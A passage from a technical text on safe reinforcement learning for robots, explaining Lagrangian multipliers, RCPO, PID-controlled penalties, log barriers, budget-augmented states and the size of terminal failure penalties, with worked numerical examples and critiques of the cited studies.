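| With a recovery policy and extra reward, Gaussian version | 22.6 | 5.8 |

Training with the recovery policy roughly halved the cost, and the extra reward reduced it further, but every policy still violated the constraint without the filter. Wang and colleagues also trained a task policy with the extra reward but no recovery policy. It gradually became safer than the unconstrained policy, but they found it still needed the recovery policy to stay safe throughout training.

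## Adding predicted risk to the policy's objective

Adding predicted risk to the policy's objective trains the policy to avoid dangerous actions itself, whereas a filter can keep a robot safe while the policy still proposes them. The standard way to do this is the Lagrangian method, which turns a limit on risk into a penalty and adjusts the penalty's weight during training.

### From a limit to a price

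Let $J_R(\pi)$ be a policy's expected return and $J_C(\pi)$ its expected cost, or its probability of failure. The agent should maximise $J_R$ while keeping $J_C$ at or below a limit $d$. The Lagrangian method combines the two in one expression:

$$L(\pi,\lambda) = J_R(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi) - d\big), \qquad \lambda \ge 0$$

The Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ is the amount of return that offsets one unit of risk in the policy's objective. For a fixed $\lambda$, the term $\lambda d$ is constant, so the policy only has to maximise $J_R - \lambda J_C$, which is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem.

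The right price isn't known in advance, so the algorithm looks for it by alternating two updates. It first improves the policy at the current price. It then raises the price if the risk is above the limit and lowers it if the risk is below, with a learning rate $\eta_\lambda$:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \eta_\lambda\,(J_C(\pi) - d)\big)$$

Suppose each extra 0.1 metres per second of walking speed adds 2 to the robot's return and 0.1 to its probability of falling. Return then rises by 20 per unit of risk, so policy updates increase the speed when $\lambda$ is below 20 and reduce it when $\lambda$ is above 20. Let each update change the speed by $0.005 \times (20 - \lambda)$, and let $\eta_\lambda$ be 100. The risk limit is 0.1, and the robot starts at 0.2 metres per second with a risk of 0.2 and a multiplier of 0.

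| Round | Multiplier during the policy update | Risk afterwards | Excess over the limit | New multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 20 |
| 2 | 20 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 40 |
| 3 | 40 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 50 |

By the third round the risk is falling but still above the limit, so the multiplier keeps rising, to 2.5 times its break-even value. In the fourth round the risk drops to 0.05, but the multiplier is still far too high at 45, so the robot keeps slowing down and stands still from the fifth round to the seventh. By the tenth round the multiplier has fallen so low that the risk is above the limit again, at 0.16.

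### The actor loss with a second critic

In soft actor-critic, the change takes one extra term. The actor minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{s \sim \mathcal{D},\, a \sim \pi_\theta}\Big[\alpha \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s) - \min_{i=1,2} Q_{\omega_i}(s,a) + \lambda\, Q_\psi(s,a)\Big]$$

The first two terms come from ordinary soft actor-critic, and $Q_\psi$ is a cost critic or a safety critic. Suppose a long stride has an estimated return of 40 and a risk of 0.4, and a short stride has a return of 30 and a risk of 0.05. With $\lambda = 20$, the long stride has a value of $40 - 8 = 32$ and the short one $30 - 1 = 29$, so the actor moves towards the long stride. With $\lambda = 40$, the values are 24 and 28, so the actor moves towards the short one.

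Thananjeyan and colleagues built this version with a safety critic as one of the methods they compared with Recovery RL. The multiplier rises when the critic's average risk estimate for the policy's actions exceeds the threshold. Only the average has to stay below the threshold, so a threshold of 0.1 allows a policy with a risk of 0.5 in one state out of ten and no risk in the others, because its average is 0.05. A filter with the same threshold would reject the policy's actions in the dangerous state.

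Separate critics for reward and safety are also used outside robotics. *LLM-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning for Energy System Topology Reconfiguration* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses them to switch lines in a power grid, with costs based on voltage violations and overloaded lines.

### Reward Constrained Policy Optimization

Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018), in *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization*, put the same weight into the reward. Their method, RCPO, trains a single critic on

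$$\hat r = r - \lambda c$$

Because expectation is linear, the value of this penalised reward is $V_R - \lambda V_C$, the expected return minus the multiplier times the expected discounted cost. If $\lambda$ stays fixed and reward and cost have the same discount, one exact critic for the penalised reward therefore gives the actor the same update direction as separate exact critics for reward and cost.

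When $\lambda$ changes, an algorithm with separate critics for return and cost adjusts faster than RCPO, which has a single critic. Suppose a state has a return of 30 and an expected cost of 0.5. When $\lambda$ rises from 20 to 40, the state's penalised value drops from 20 to 10. The algorithm with two critics gets the new value immediately by subtracting 40 times the cost estimate from the return estimate, while RCPO's critic has to learn it over many updates. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) uses separate critics for this reason.

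RCPO also allows the constraint to differ from the penalty. For instance, average motor torque over an episode isn't a discounted sum, so an ordinary critic can't learn it directly. Tessler and colleagues train the critic on the discounted torque at each step and use it only to guide the policy. They update the multiplier with the measured average, so their method can enforce the original limit even though the critic predicts something slightly different.

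In an off-policy version, stored penalised rewards go out of date when the multiplier changes. *Balancing Constraints and Rewards with Meta-Gradient D4PG* (Calian, Mankowitz et al., 2020) adapts RCPO to D4PG, an off-policy actor-critic algorithm. The adapted algorithm stores the reward and the cost separately and combines them with the current multiplier whenever it draws a batch. It updates the multiplier using the total penalties of recent episodes, which it keeps in a second buffer.

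### Three learning speeds and a convergence theorem

RCPO updates the critic fastest, the actor more slowly and the multiplier slowest. The policy and the multiplier therefore stay almost fixed while the critic learns their value, and the actor can nearly finish adapting to the multiplier before it changes much. In the worked example, the multiplier changed too fast for this.

The proof requires each learning rate to shrink towards zero, slowly enough that its sum over all updates is infinite but fast enough that the sum of its squares is finite. Each slower rate must also become negligible compared with the next faster one. Rates of $1/k^{0.6}$ for the critic, $1/k^{0.8}$ for the actor and $1/k$ for the multiplier at update $k$ would meet these conditions.

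Tessler and colleagues prove that, under these conditions and some standard ones on noise and stability, RCPO converges with probability 1 to a policy that satisfies the constraint. The strongest assumption is that every local minimum of the discounted penalty also satisfies the original constraint. In their torque example, a policy that applies no torque meets the limit and minimises the penalty. Gradient descent only needs to be able to reach such a policy from any starting point.

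A walking robot could violate this assumption. Suppose the limit is falls in 10% of episodes, and the robot has learned a crouched gait that falls in 20%, but any small change to the gait causes more falls. Gradient descent then cannot reduce the risk, however high the multiplier rises, and the robot keeps its crouched gait. Tessler and colleagues note that without the assumption, the method may settle on a policy that breaks the constraint, and the penalty then only discourages violations.

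Even when every assumption holds, the theorem guarantees only that the policy is within the limit at the end of training. It doesn't guarantee the highest reward or restrict violations during training. Stooke and colleagues point out that a multiplier that updates slowly makes many violations likely before the penalty takes full effect.

The experiments also depart from the theory. In the robot tasks, the learning rate was 0.0003 for the actor, 0.00015 for the critic and 0.0000005 for the multiplier. The multiplier was the slowest, as the proof requires, but the critic's rate was lower than the actor's. To avoid oscillation, Tessler and colleagues also reduced the multiplier's rate over time, multiplying it by $1 - 10^{-9}$. Even if they did this at each of the million steps, the rate would have dropped by only 0.1%, so the tiny starting rate must have done more than the decay to prevent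 oscillation.

With a 25% limit on average torque, RCPO's final torque ranged from 15.2% to 26.7% on six simulated robots and was slightly above the limit on three of them. The result least favourable to RCPO was on the two-legged walker, where it reached a reward of 592 with a torque of 25.2%, while PPO with no penalty reached 3,364 with a torque of 24.6%. A policy within the limit could therefore earn more than five times the reward that RCPO did. The penalty may have pushed the robot towards a weak gait early in training, from which it never recovered.

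In a grid world where a rover had to reach a goal without hitting rocks, RCPO learned faster and more steadily than a Lagrangian method that used whole-episode returns without a critic for the penalty. This was true whether the probability of a crash was limited to 1% or 50%.

### Subtracting the safety critic's estimate

Thananjeyan and colleagues tested a variant of RCPO that subtracts the safety critic's estimate from the reward:

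$$\hat r = r - \lambda\, Q_{\text{safe}}(s,a)$$

With the ordinary penalty, the robot loses reward only when it falls, and the reward critic has to propagate that loss back to earlier steps one at a time. A penalty on predicted risk lowers the reward sooner, at the risky step before the fall. The penalty's weight still adapts during training, whereas SORL, which also changes the reward according to predicted risk, uses a fixed significance factor.

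However, the variant counts the same fall several times. In the corridor with a pit, the safety critic's estimates for A, B, C and D are 0.130, 0.216, 0.36 and 0.6. Ignoring the reward discount, an agent that walks from A into the pit loses about $1.3\lambda$ before it falls, while one that starts in D loses only $0.6\lambda$. An ordinary penalty would subtract $\lambda$ once in either case. The policy therefore no longer maximises the Lagrangian $J_R - \lambda J_C$, and the convergence theorem for RCPO doesn't cover the variant. Adjusting the multiplier changes the overall strength of the penalty but doesn't correct how it is spread over the steps.

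### Why the multiplier oscillates

The plain multiplier update adds up every past excess of risk over the limit, which control engineers call integral control. The sum grows while the risk is above the limit, so it peaks just as the risk falls back to the limit, when the penalty should ease. Stooke and colleagues found this pattern in training runs, where the multiplier lagged the cost by a quarter of a cycle.

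The mathematics is that of a weight on a spring. Let $x$ be a single policy parameter such as speed, $f(x)$ the negative return and $g(x)$ the excess risk. If both updates run continuously, $\dot x = -f' - \lambda g'$ and $\dot\lambda = \eta_\lambda\, g$. Differentiating the first equation and inserting the second gives

$$\ddot x + (f'' + \lambda g'')\,\dot x + \eta_\lambda\, g\, g' = 0$$

The last term pulls the speed back towards the limit like a spring, and the middle term damps the swings. In the worked example, return and risk are both linear in speed, so $f''$ and $g''$ are zero, the middle term vanishes, and the swings are not damped.

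Stooke and colleagues add friction through the multiplier. Their rule comes from proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control, a standard method in engineering:

$$\lambda = \max\big(0,\ K_P\,\Delta + K_I\, I + K_D\, \partial\big)$$

Here $\Delta$ is the current excess $J_C - d$, $I$ is the running sum of past excesses, which may not drop below 0, and $\partial$ is the increase in cost since the last update, or 0 if the cost fell. The three $K$ values weight the terms, and the plain method uses only $K_I$. The proportional term adds $K_P\,(g')^2$ to the friction in the spring equation. The derivative term raises the multiplier as soon as the cost starts to climb, even if still below the limit.

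The next table repeats the walking example with $K_I = 100$, first alone and then with $K_P = 100$.

| Round | Risk, plain update | Multiplier, plain update | Risk, with proportional term | Multiplier, with proportional term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.30 | 40 | 0.20 | 40 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 45 | 0.05 | 20 |
| 6 | 0 | 25 | 0.075 | 15 |
| 8 | 0.025 | 7.5 | 0.113 | 20 |
| 10 | 0.156 | 11.9 | 0.106 | 21.3 |

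With the proportional term, the robot never stops walking, and by the tenth round the risk is close to its limit of 0.1.

Another problem is that a large multiplier $\lambda$ makes the policy's updates larger. Stooke and colleagues divide the objective by $1 + \lambda$, so the weights on reward and cost always add up to 1. With $\lambda = 49$, the weights are 0.02 on reward and 0.98 on cost.

They added the PID rule to PPO and tested it on simulated robots in Safety Gym. On a difficult task with a four-legged robot, the proportional term removed the oscillations at four cost limits while reward stayed high. Raising $K_I$ alone also reduced oscillation, but the multiplier then jumped between extremes and reward was lower. In four environments, with four runs per setting, the proportional term reduced total violations during training over a wide range of $K_I$ values. The derivative term could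 prevent the first overshoot.

The rule still needs suitable $K$ values, which depend on the scale of the reward. Multiplying every reward by 10 makes the right multiplier 10 times higher. Stooke and colleagues remove this dependence by rescaling the cost gradient to the same length as the reward gradient. On a simple navigation task, learning was then almost the same for rewards that differed in scale by a factor of 100.

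*Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* uses soft actor-critic to steer a car around an obstacle on a slippery road, with PID control adjusting the multiplier on a safety cost. The cost is 0 while a reachability critic rates the car's state as safe, and it rises to 1 as the predicted violation becomes more severe. In simulation, the plain multiplier update caused a drop in reward early in training and more variation between runs. The trained cars avoided a collision in all ten runs with either update. With PID control, all ten also reached the target without leaving the road or turning too far, compared with nine for the plain update.

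The trained policies' results differed by only one run, which is weak evidence that PID control produces a better policy. The steadier training is the better argument for it here. The paper also describes a test on a real car at about 15 metres per second, which slid sideways less under the learned policy than under a conventional planner and controller. That test didn't include a policy trained with the plain multiplier, so it can't show how much PID control contributed.

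### Learning the multiplier's learning rate

MetaL, a method by Calian and colleagues, tunes the multiplier's learning rate automatically. It first updates the multiplier from the penalties of recent episodes, as their version of RCPO does. It then splits a batch of stored steps in two, updates the critic and the actor with the first part, and measures the critic's error on the second. It works out how a slightly different learning rate for the multiplier would have changed this error, and adjusts that rate to reduce the error.

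When the critic's updates are small, their formula for this adjustment works as follows. If the cost is above the limit and the penalised reward turns out better than the critic predicted, the learning rate goes up and the penalty for violations grows faster. If the reward turns out worse than predicted, the rate goes down, so the penalty grows more slowly when it is already hurting performance more than expected.

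Slowing the penalty's rise when the task is going badly makes sense for what Calian and colleagues call soft constraints, which an agent may break without disaster, such as a target for energy use. It would be a poor choice for a robot that breaks when it falls. Slowing the rise also helps if an engineer sets a limit that no policy can meet, because a plain multiplier would keep rising until the agent ignored its task. On four simulated robots, Calian and colleagues report a better balance of reward and violations than with their version of RCPO or a fixed weight.

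### Log barriers

A log barrier removes the multiplier and makes the penalty depend directly on how close the policy is to its limit. For an excess $x = J_C - d$, which is negative while the policy is within the limit, the penalty is

$$\psi(x) = -\frac{1}{\mu}\log(-x)$$

A barrier penalty grows to infinity as the cost approaches the limit. Because it doesn't accumulate past violations, it doesn't stay high after the cost falls, which avoids the main cause of oscillation.

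The barrier stops the policy short of the limit. In the walking example, the best risk under the barrier is $0.1 - 1/(20\mu)$, which is 0.05 for $\mu = 1$ and 0.095 for $\mu = 10$. More seriously, the logarithm is undefined when the policy is over the limit, as an untrained policy often is. Stooke and colleagues raise both objections to earlier barrier methods. Capping the penalty doesn't help, because a constant penalty has no gradient to move the policy back under the limit.

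Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Smoothed Log Barrier Function*, replace the steepest part of the curve with a straight line:

$$\tilde\psi(x) = \begin{cases} \psi(x) & \text{for } x \le -1/\mu^2 \\[4pt] \dfrac{1 + 2\log\mu}{\mu} + \mu x & \text{for } x > -1/\mu^2 \end{cases}$$

The two parts have the same value and the same slope, $\mu$, where they meet. The CSAC-LB algorithm adds this penalty to the actor loss of soft actor-critic in place of $\lambda Q_\psi$. It also shifts the curve so that the penalty does not affect the policy until the cost critic's estimate exceeds the limit.

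With the paper's setting of $\mu = 2$, the shifted penalty works like a multiplier of 0.5 just above the limit, 1 at an excess of 0.5, and 2 from an excess of 0.75 upwards. Under the formula, the penalty grows linearly with the violation, although the paper describes the growth as exponential. A multiplier capped at 2 couldn't restrain the robot in the walking example, which gains 20 units of return per unit of risk. The engineer would still have to balance reward and cost by scaling the reward down or the cost up.

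In the experiments, CSAC-LB was the only one of four methods that learned to make a simulated four-legged robot walk at both target speeds, and the only one whose policy worked on the real robot. In a navigation task, soft actor-critic with a multiplier also learned a good policy but got worse later in training. As an additional safeguard in the walking tasks, the environment subtracted 800 from the reward when the robot lost its balance.

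### When no single weight gives the best policy

All these methods look for a weight on risk, but sometimes no single weight corresponds to the best policy. Suppose a robot has only two policies. The fast policy has a reward of 10 and a cost of 1 per episode, the idle policy has a reward and a cost of 0, and the limit on expected cost is 0.5. The robot does best by tossing a coin before each episode to choose between them, which gives an expected reward of 5 and an expected cost of 0.5.

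With a weight $\lambda$, the fast policy has a value of $10 - \lambda$ and the idle one has a value of 0. If $\lambda$ is below 10, the agent should always go fast, which breaks the limit. If it is above 10, the agent should always stay idle, which leaves the allowed risk unused. At exactly 10, both policies and every mixture of them have the same value, so no weight makes the even split the only optimum.

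In *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) give a similar example and conclude that the usual multiplier methods can fail to find the optimal policy. The entropy bonus in soft actor-critic reduces the problem. If a single action decides between the two policies, the bonus breaks the tie at $\lambda = 10$ in favour of the even split, because that is the most random choice.

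**Averaging policies.** The multiplier's swings can themselves produce the right mixture. If it moves back and forth around 10, training alternates between the fast and the idle policy. The engineer can save the policy from every round and pick one at random before each episode. Since each update adds at least $\eta_\lambda$ times the excess to the multiplier, a multiplier that starts at 0 and ends at $\lambda_K$ after $K$ rounds guarantees

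$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(J_C(\pi_k) - d\big) \ \le\ \frac{\lambda_K}{\eta_\lambda K}$$

If the multiplier is 10 after 1,000 rounds with a learning rate of 1, the average excess cost over the whole collection of policies is at most 0.01. The last policy may still be the fast one, which has twice the allowed cost.

**Adding the multiplier to the state.** Calvo-Fullana and colleagues train one policy that receives the multiplier as an extra input, and they keep updating the multiplier after training. In the example, the policy learns to go fast when the multiplier is below 10 and to stay idle when it is above 10. Suppose the multiplier starts at 9 with a learning rate of 4. A fast episode raises it by $4 \times 0.5 = 2$ to 11, and an idle episode brings it back to 9. The robot alternates between fast and idle episodes, with an average reward of 5 and an average cost of 0.5. This oscillation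 is a fault during training, but it makes this policy optimal. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that their method samples actions from the optimal policy.

**Adding the remaining budget to the state.** Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, instead tell the policy how much cost it may still incur in the current episode. The remaining budget $z$ starts at the limit and shrinks with each cost:

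$$z_{t+1} = \frac{z_t - c_t}{\gamma_c}, \qquad z_0 = d$$

Dividing by the discount $\gamma_c$ accounts for the lower weight of later costs. Once the budget is below 0, a large penalty replaces the ordinary reward. The policy can behave differently in the same physical state depending on the remaining budget. For instance, the agent can walk fast when it has plenty left and carefully when it has little. Sootla and colleagues implement this as a change to the environment, so it works with any base algorithm. A policy trained with one budget can also work with other budgets.

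This approach is stricter because the budget applies to every episode, not only to the average. Choosing between the fast and the idle policy by coin toss would exceed the budget in half of all episodes. In theory, the guarantee needs an infinite penalty, which Sootla and colleagues approximate with a large finite one. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) also adds the accumulated cost to the state and shows that the penalty determines the type of limit. An infinite penalty enforces the limit on every trajectory, while other penalties can produce limits on the tail of the cost distribution, such as CVaR.

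A budget helps more when harm builds up gradually than when it happens all at once. If the fast policy's cost comes from 100 hard landings of 0.01 each, the robot can walk fast for 50 landings and then stop, for a reward of about 5. If it comes from a single fall that costs 1, the remaining budget stays at 0.5 until the robot falls. The robot has to avoid falling altogether, and the safety critic is again its only source of advance warning.

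## Fixed penalties and how large they must be

Instead of adjusting a multiplier during training, an engineer can fix the price of a failure in advance and subtract it from the reward whenever the agent reaches an unsafe state:

$$\hat r = r - p\,c$$

Here $c$ is the safety signal and $p$ is the penalty. The difficulty is choosing $p$.

Suppose the walking robot can stand still, walk carefully or run. Standing still earns nothing and never leads to a fall. Careful walking earns 50 per episode and ends in a fall 2% of the time. Running earns 100 and ends in a fall half the time. The table gives the expected return after the penalty.

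| Penalty | Standing still | Careful walking | Running | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50 | 100 | Running |
| 50 | 0 | 49 | 75 | Running |
| 500 | 0 | 40 | −150 | Careful walking |
| 5,000 | 0 | −50 | −2,400 | Standing still |

Careful walking is best only if the penalty is between about 104 and 2,500. The engineer can't calculate this range before training, because it depends on how often each gait leads to a fall. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* uses penalties of 1 and 1,000 for its two penalty baselines, which suggests how uncertain the choice is.

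Even a penalty in the right range can stop the robot from learning to walk. An untrained robot might earn 5 per attempt and fall 60% of the time. With a penalty of 500 per fall, its average return is −295, so it may learn to stand still and never discover that careful walking earns 40. *CSPO* (2026) warns that large penalties also make learning noisier. A penalty of 1,000 incurred in 1% of episodes lowers the average return by only 10, but has a standard deviation of about 99.

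If every step has a negative reward and the penalty for entering an unsafe state is small, the best policy can be to enter one. *ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which each move has a reward of −1, the goal is two moves away, an unsafe state is one move away, and reaching either ends the episode. The total reward is −2 for reaching the goal and −1 for entering the unsafe state, so the best policy always enters the unsafe state unless the reward for doing so is below −2.

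### Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

Changing a reward can have side effects. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) describes an experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm, who rewarded an agent for riding a bicycle towards a goal but didn't penalise it for riding away, so it learned to ride in circles.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) found a form of shaping that avoids this. They give every state a potential $\Phi(s)$ and add the discounted change in potential to the reward:

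$$F(s,a,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

If the bicycle gains potential by riding towards the goal, it loses that potential when it turns back, so circling earns nothing extra.

To prove that the best policy stays the same, take the Bellman equation for the best policy's values, $Q^*$, and subtract $\Phi(s)$ from both sides. Adding and subtracting $\gamma\Phi(s')$ on the right gives

$$Q^*(s,a) - \Phi(s) = \mathbb{E}\Big[r + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) + \gamma \max_{a'}\big(Q^*(s',a') - \Phi(s')\big)\Big]$$

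This is the Bellman equation for the shaped reward $r + F$, and its solution is $Q^*(s,a) - \Phi(s)$. Shaping therefore subtracts the same amount from the value of every action in a state, so the best action doesn't change. Wiewiora (2011) proves that an agent without shaping makes the same updates as one with shaping if its initial $Q$ values are higher by $\Phi$. A good potential can speed up learning in the same way as a good initial guess of the $Q$ values.

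This guarantee is a drawback for safety. Suppose an engineer gives fallen states a potential of −100 and all other states, including the final state after a fall, a potential of 0. With a discount of 0.99, the robot loses 99 when it falls. When it moves to the final state one step later, it gains 100, which discounts to 99 and cancels the penalty. If the fastest gait ends in a fall and is the best policy under the original reward, it is still the best policy under any potential-based shaping.

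Safety shaping therefore cannot be potential-based when the best policy under the original reward is unsafe. According to the course notes *Reward Shaping*, Ng and colleagues also proved a partial converse: any other added term changes the best policy in at least some environments. Engineers often accept that risk for ordinary shaping too. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a study of humanoid running, reports that most successful uses of reinforcement learning in robotics have relied on simpler shaping terms that are not guaranteed to preserve the best policy.

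The two kinds of shaping can work together. A fixed penalty can make the safe policy the best one, while a potential based on the safety critic's estimate gives the robot an earlier signal of danger. Unlike the RCPO variant that subtracts predicted risk at every step, the combination wouldn't count the same fall several times.

### A bound on the terminal penalty

Thomas and colleagues calculate how large a penalty must be to make every unsafe action worse than every safe one. They assume that outcomes are deterministic and that rewards lie between $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$. They alter the problem so that a robot that reaches an unsafe state stays there forever and receives a reward of $-C$ at every step.

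Consider an action that leads to a failure at most $H$ steps later. At best, the robot earns $r_{\max}$ for $H$ steps and then $-C$ at every step, for a total of

$$(1-\gamma^H)\,\frac{r_{\max}}{1-\gamma} \;-\; \gamma^H\,\frac{C}{1-\gamma}$$

An endless reward of 1 per step is worth $1/(1-\gamma)$, and the first $H$ steps make up a share of $1-\gamma^H$ of that.

After a safe action, the robot can stay safe forever. At worst, it earns $r_{\min}$ at every step, for a total of $r_{\min}/(1-\gamma)$. The safe action is certain to be better if

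$$(1-\gamma^H)\,r_{\max} - \gamma^H C < r_{\min}$$

Solving for $C$ gives the bound:

$$C > \frac{r_{\max} - r_{\min}}{\gamma^H} - r_{\max}$$

For rewards between −1 and 1, a discount of 0.99 and $H = 10$, $\gamma^H$ is about 0.904, so $C$ must exceed $2/0.904 - 1$, or about 1.21. The robot incurs this penalty at every step forever, for a discounted total of $1.21/(1-0.99)$, or about 121.

The required penalty grows exponentially with $H$. At 50 actions per second, a failure that takes one second to develop has an $H$ of 50.

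| Longest delay $H$ | Minimum $C$ per step | Total penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.02 | 102 |
| 10 | 1.21 | 121 |
| 50 | 2.31 | 231 |
| 100 | 4.46 | 446 |
| 500 | 303 | about 30,300 |

The proof has a small counting error. Thomas and colleagues define the horizon as the longest delay between entering an irrecoverable state and failing, but the robot takes the unsafe action one step before it enters that state. The exponent should therefore be $H+1$, which raises the minimum in the example from 1.21 to 1.23.

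The bound is often much higher than necessary because it compares the best possible unsafe behaviour with the worst possible safe behaviour. In the example, a total penalty of about 11 would be enough if the robot could always earn at least 0 while staying safe.

Adding a constant to every ordinary reward also lowers the bound, because the robot then loses more future reward when it falls. If the rewards range from 0 to 2 instead of −1 to 1, the minimum $C$ drops from 1.21 to 0.21. In *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) trained agents to balance a pendulum and added 5 to the reward at each step so that an agent wouldn't gain by ending the episode early.

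### Charging the penalty only once

The proof fails if the algorithm subtracts $C$ once and ends the episode. With $C = 1.21$, the unsafe action can then earn about 9.6 over ten steps and lose only 1.1 to the discounted penalty, for a return of 8.5. The worst safe behaviour has a return of −100, so the robot may prefer to fall.

A single penalty works if it equals the discounted sum of a penalty of $C$ at every step from then on, $C/(1-\gamma)$, which is 100 times $C$ at a discount of 0.99. Thomas and colleagues use this amount when they train the critic. It is easy to apply $C$ only once by mistake, because most simulators end the episode at a fall and return only one last reward. SORL uses the same terminal penalty, so how often the algorithm applies it matters there too.

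In *Safe Value Functions*, Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) derive a bound directly for a single penalty. For the same rewards, discount and delay, their formula gives about 124, slightly more than 121, because it counts the unsafe action's own step and allows the robot to earn a reward at the moment of failure.

Massiani and colleagues also prove that any penalty larger than the smallest sufficient one gives the same best policy. When outcomes are certain, a robot that starts in a recoverable state can avoid failure, so the best safe policy never incurs the penalty. The robot in the first example, however, stands still at a penalty of 5,000 because even its careful gait sometimes leads to a fall. They still expect the smallest sufficient penalty to work best in practice, because very large ones can hinder exploration and cause numerical problems.

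### When outcomes are random

Thomas and colleagues sketch an extension to random outcomes, but leave experiments to future work. An action counts as too risky if even the best later behaviour leaves a failure probability of at least $p$. They assume that every such action leads to a failure within $H$ steps with probability at least $q$. One of their two conditions on the penalty is

$$C > \frac{r_{\max}(1-q\gamma^H) - (1-p)\,r_{\min}}{q\gamma^H - p}$$

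The bound is valid only if the denominator is positive, which requires $q$ to be larger than $p$. But their appendix also notes that $q$ can't exceed $p$, which would make the denominator negative. The formula can work if there is a clear gap between safe and risky actions. If every risky action fails at least 90% of the time within ten steps and every other action can keep the risk below 10%, the earlier example needs a $C$ of about 1.52. A walking robot has no such gap because its risk rises gradually with speed.

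Nangue Tasse and colleagues derive a penalty for random environments without discounting, in which every episode eventually ends:

$$\bar R = \min\Big\{R_{\min},\ (R_{\min} - R_{\max})\,\frac{D}{K}\Big\}$$

Here $\bar R$ is the reward for entering an unsafe state, and $D$ is the longest expected time to the end of an episode. The controllability $K$ measures how much the choice of policy affects the probability of ending safely. With rewards between −1 and 1 and a $D$ of 100 steps, the penalty is 200 if $K = 1$ and 2,000 if $K = 0.1$. The penalty must be larger when the robot's actions have less influence on its safety, so that a small reduction in risk still outweighs the other rewards.

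The paper defines $K$ as the smallest difference in safety between any two policies. Two equally safe policies would make $K$ 0 and the penalty infinite, so the formula is useful only if $K$ excludes such pairs. The paper also presents the result as the smallest penalty that works, but some tasks need less. For example, if every step gives a reward of $-1$ and the goal is closer than the unsafe state, the best policy is safe without any penalty.

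### Imagined failures in SMBPO

Even a penalty of the right size can't help a robot avoid a fall that is missing from the critic's training data. Thomas and colleagues' algorithm, Safe Model-Based Policy Optimization (SMBPO), learns to predict the robot's movements so that many of the falls can happen in short simulated runs. It builds on model-based policy optimization (MBPO), which trains soft actor-critic on a mixture of real and predicted steps.

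After collecting some initial data with a random policy, SMBPO repeats these steps:

1. The robot completes one episode with the current policy and stores the data.
2. The algorithm retrains several neural networks to predict the next state and reward.
3. It calculates $C$ from the bound, using the lowest and highest rewards so far.
4. It picks stored states and predicts what would happen if the robot followed its policy for ten steps from each one. At every step, it chooses one of the networks at random to make the prediction.
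5. It trains the critic and the actor on batches with 10% real and 90% predicted steps.

When a step ends in an unsafe state, the critic's target is

$$y = r - \gamma\,\frac{C}{1-\gamma}$$

In the earlier example, the value of a long stride drops by about 120 if the networks predict that it will end in a fall. The policy can then learn to avoid the stride before the robot tries it. This works only if the algorithm can detect a fall from the predicted state, for instance from the robot's height and tilt.

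The runs should be at least as long as the delay before a failure, but prediction errors build up with each step. Thomas and colleagues tried five and ten steps and found ten slightly better. If a fall takes 50 steps to develop, a ten-step run would include it only by starting with the robot already close to falling.

Their safety theorem requires a model that predicts a set of possible next states and always includes the true one. The critic then uses the worst state in the set. Under this cautious estimate, every unsafe action has a value below $r_{\min}/(1-\gamma)$, or −100 in the example. So if any action has a value of at least −100, the policy with the highest estimated value picks a safe one.

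SMBPO uses average predictions because the worst-case version was too cautious and explored poorly. It also samples its actions, as soft actor-critic does, while the theorem covers a policy that always takes the highest-value action. *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) finds that with an entropy bonus, a large enough penalty can make unsafe actions very unlikely but doesn't rule them out. For example, at a temperature of 1, an action whose value is 5 lower than another's is still about 0.7% as likely to be chosen.

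Thomas and colleagues tested SMBPO on a simulated one-legged hopper, half-cheetah, four-legged ant and humanoid, with five random seeds each. SMBPO earned similar or higher returns than Recovery RL, SQRL, a Lagrangian method and a version of RCPO, with a fraction of their violations. Those methods don't use a learned model, so this comparison can't separate the effect of the penalty from that of the model. MBPO is the same algorithm as SMBPO with $C = 0$, so comparing those two shows the penalty's effect more clearly. MBPO learned about as fast but had more violations. When Thomas and colleagues set $C$ by hand, larger values substantially reduced violations but slowed the growth of reward.

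### Experiments for and against penalties

Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) found in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces* that penalties failed to keep an agent within its bounds. In two tasks, the agent had to move a ball towards a changing target while keeping it within a line segment or a cube. In the other two, it had to steer a spaceship to a target without touching the walls. Leaving the allowed area ended the episode.

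They trained the agents with DDPG, an off-policy actor-critic algorithm, and penalised them for getting too close to a boundary. The penalty was 1 for the ball, whose reward was at most 1 per step, and 1,000 for the spaceship, which earned 1,000 for reaching its target. They tried six widths for the penalised zone, with ten seeds each. In every task and at every width, a significant share of test episodes ended in a violation. The best width differed between tasks, and wider zones weren't consistently better or worse. The penalty improved reward for the ball but led to very negative returns for the spaceship.

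The paper's own method, which corrects each action before the agent carries it out, had no violations in any run of the four tasks. That count leaves out the 1,000 episodes of random actions per task used to train the correction, some of which could end in violations.

The experiment is weaker evidence against large penalties, because Dalal and colleagues tuned the width of the penalised zone but not the size of the penalty. With rewards between −1,000 and 1,000 and the experiment's discount of 0.99, Thomas and colleagues' bound requires a single penalty of at least 100,000 for hitting a wall. A smaller penalty might be enough, but its placement may also have been a problem. If a spaceship lost 1,000 on every step in the penalised zone, hitting the wall would have stopped the losses.

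Dalal and colleagues note that a penalty of any size has no effect until the agent has broken the constraint often enough to learn from it.

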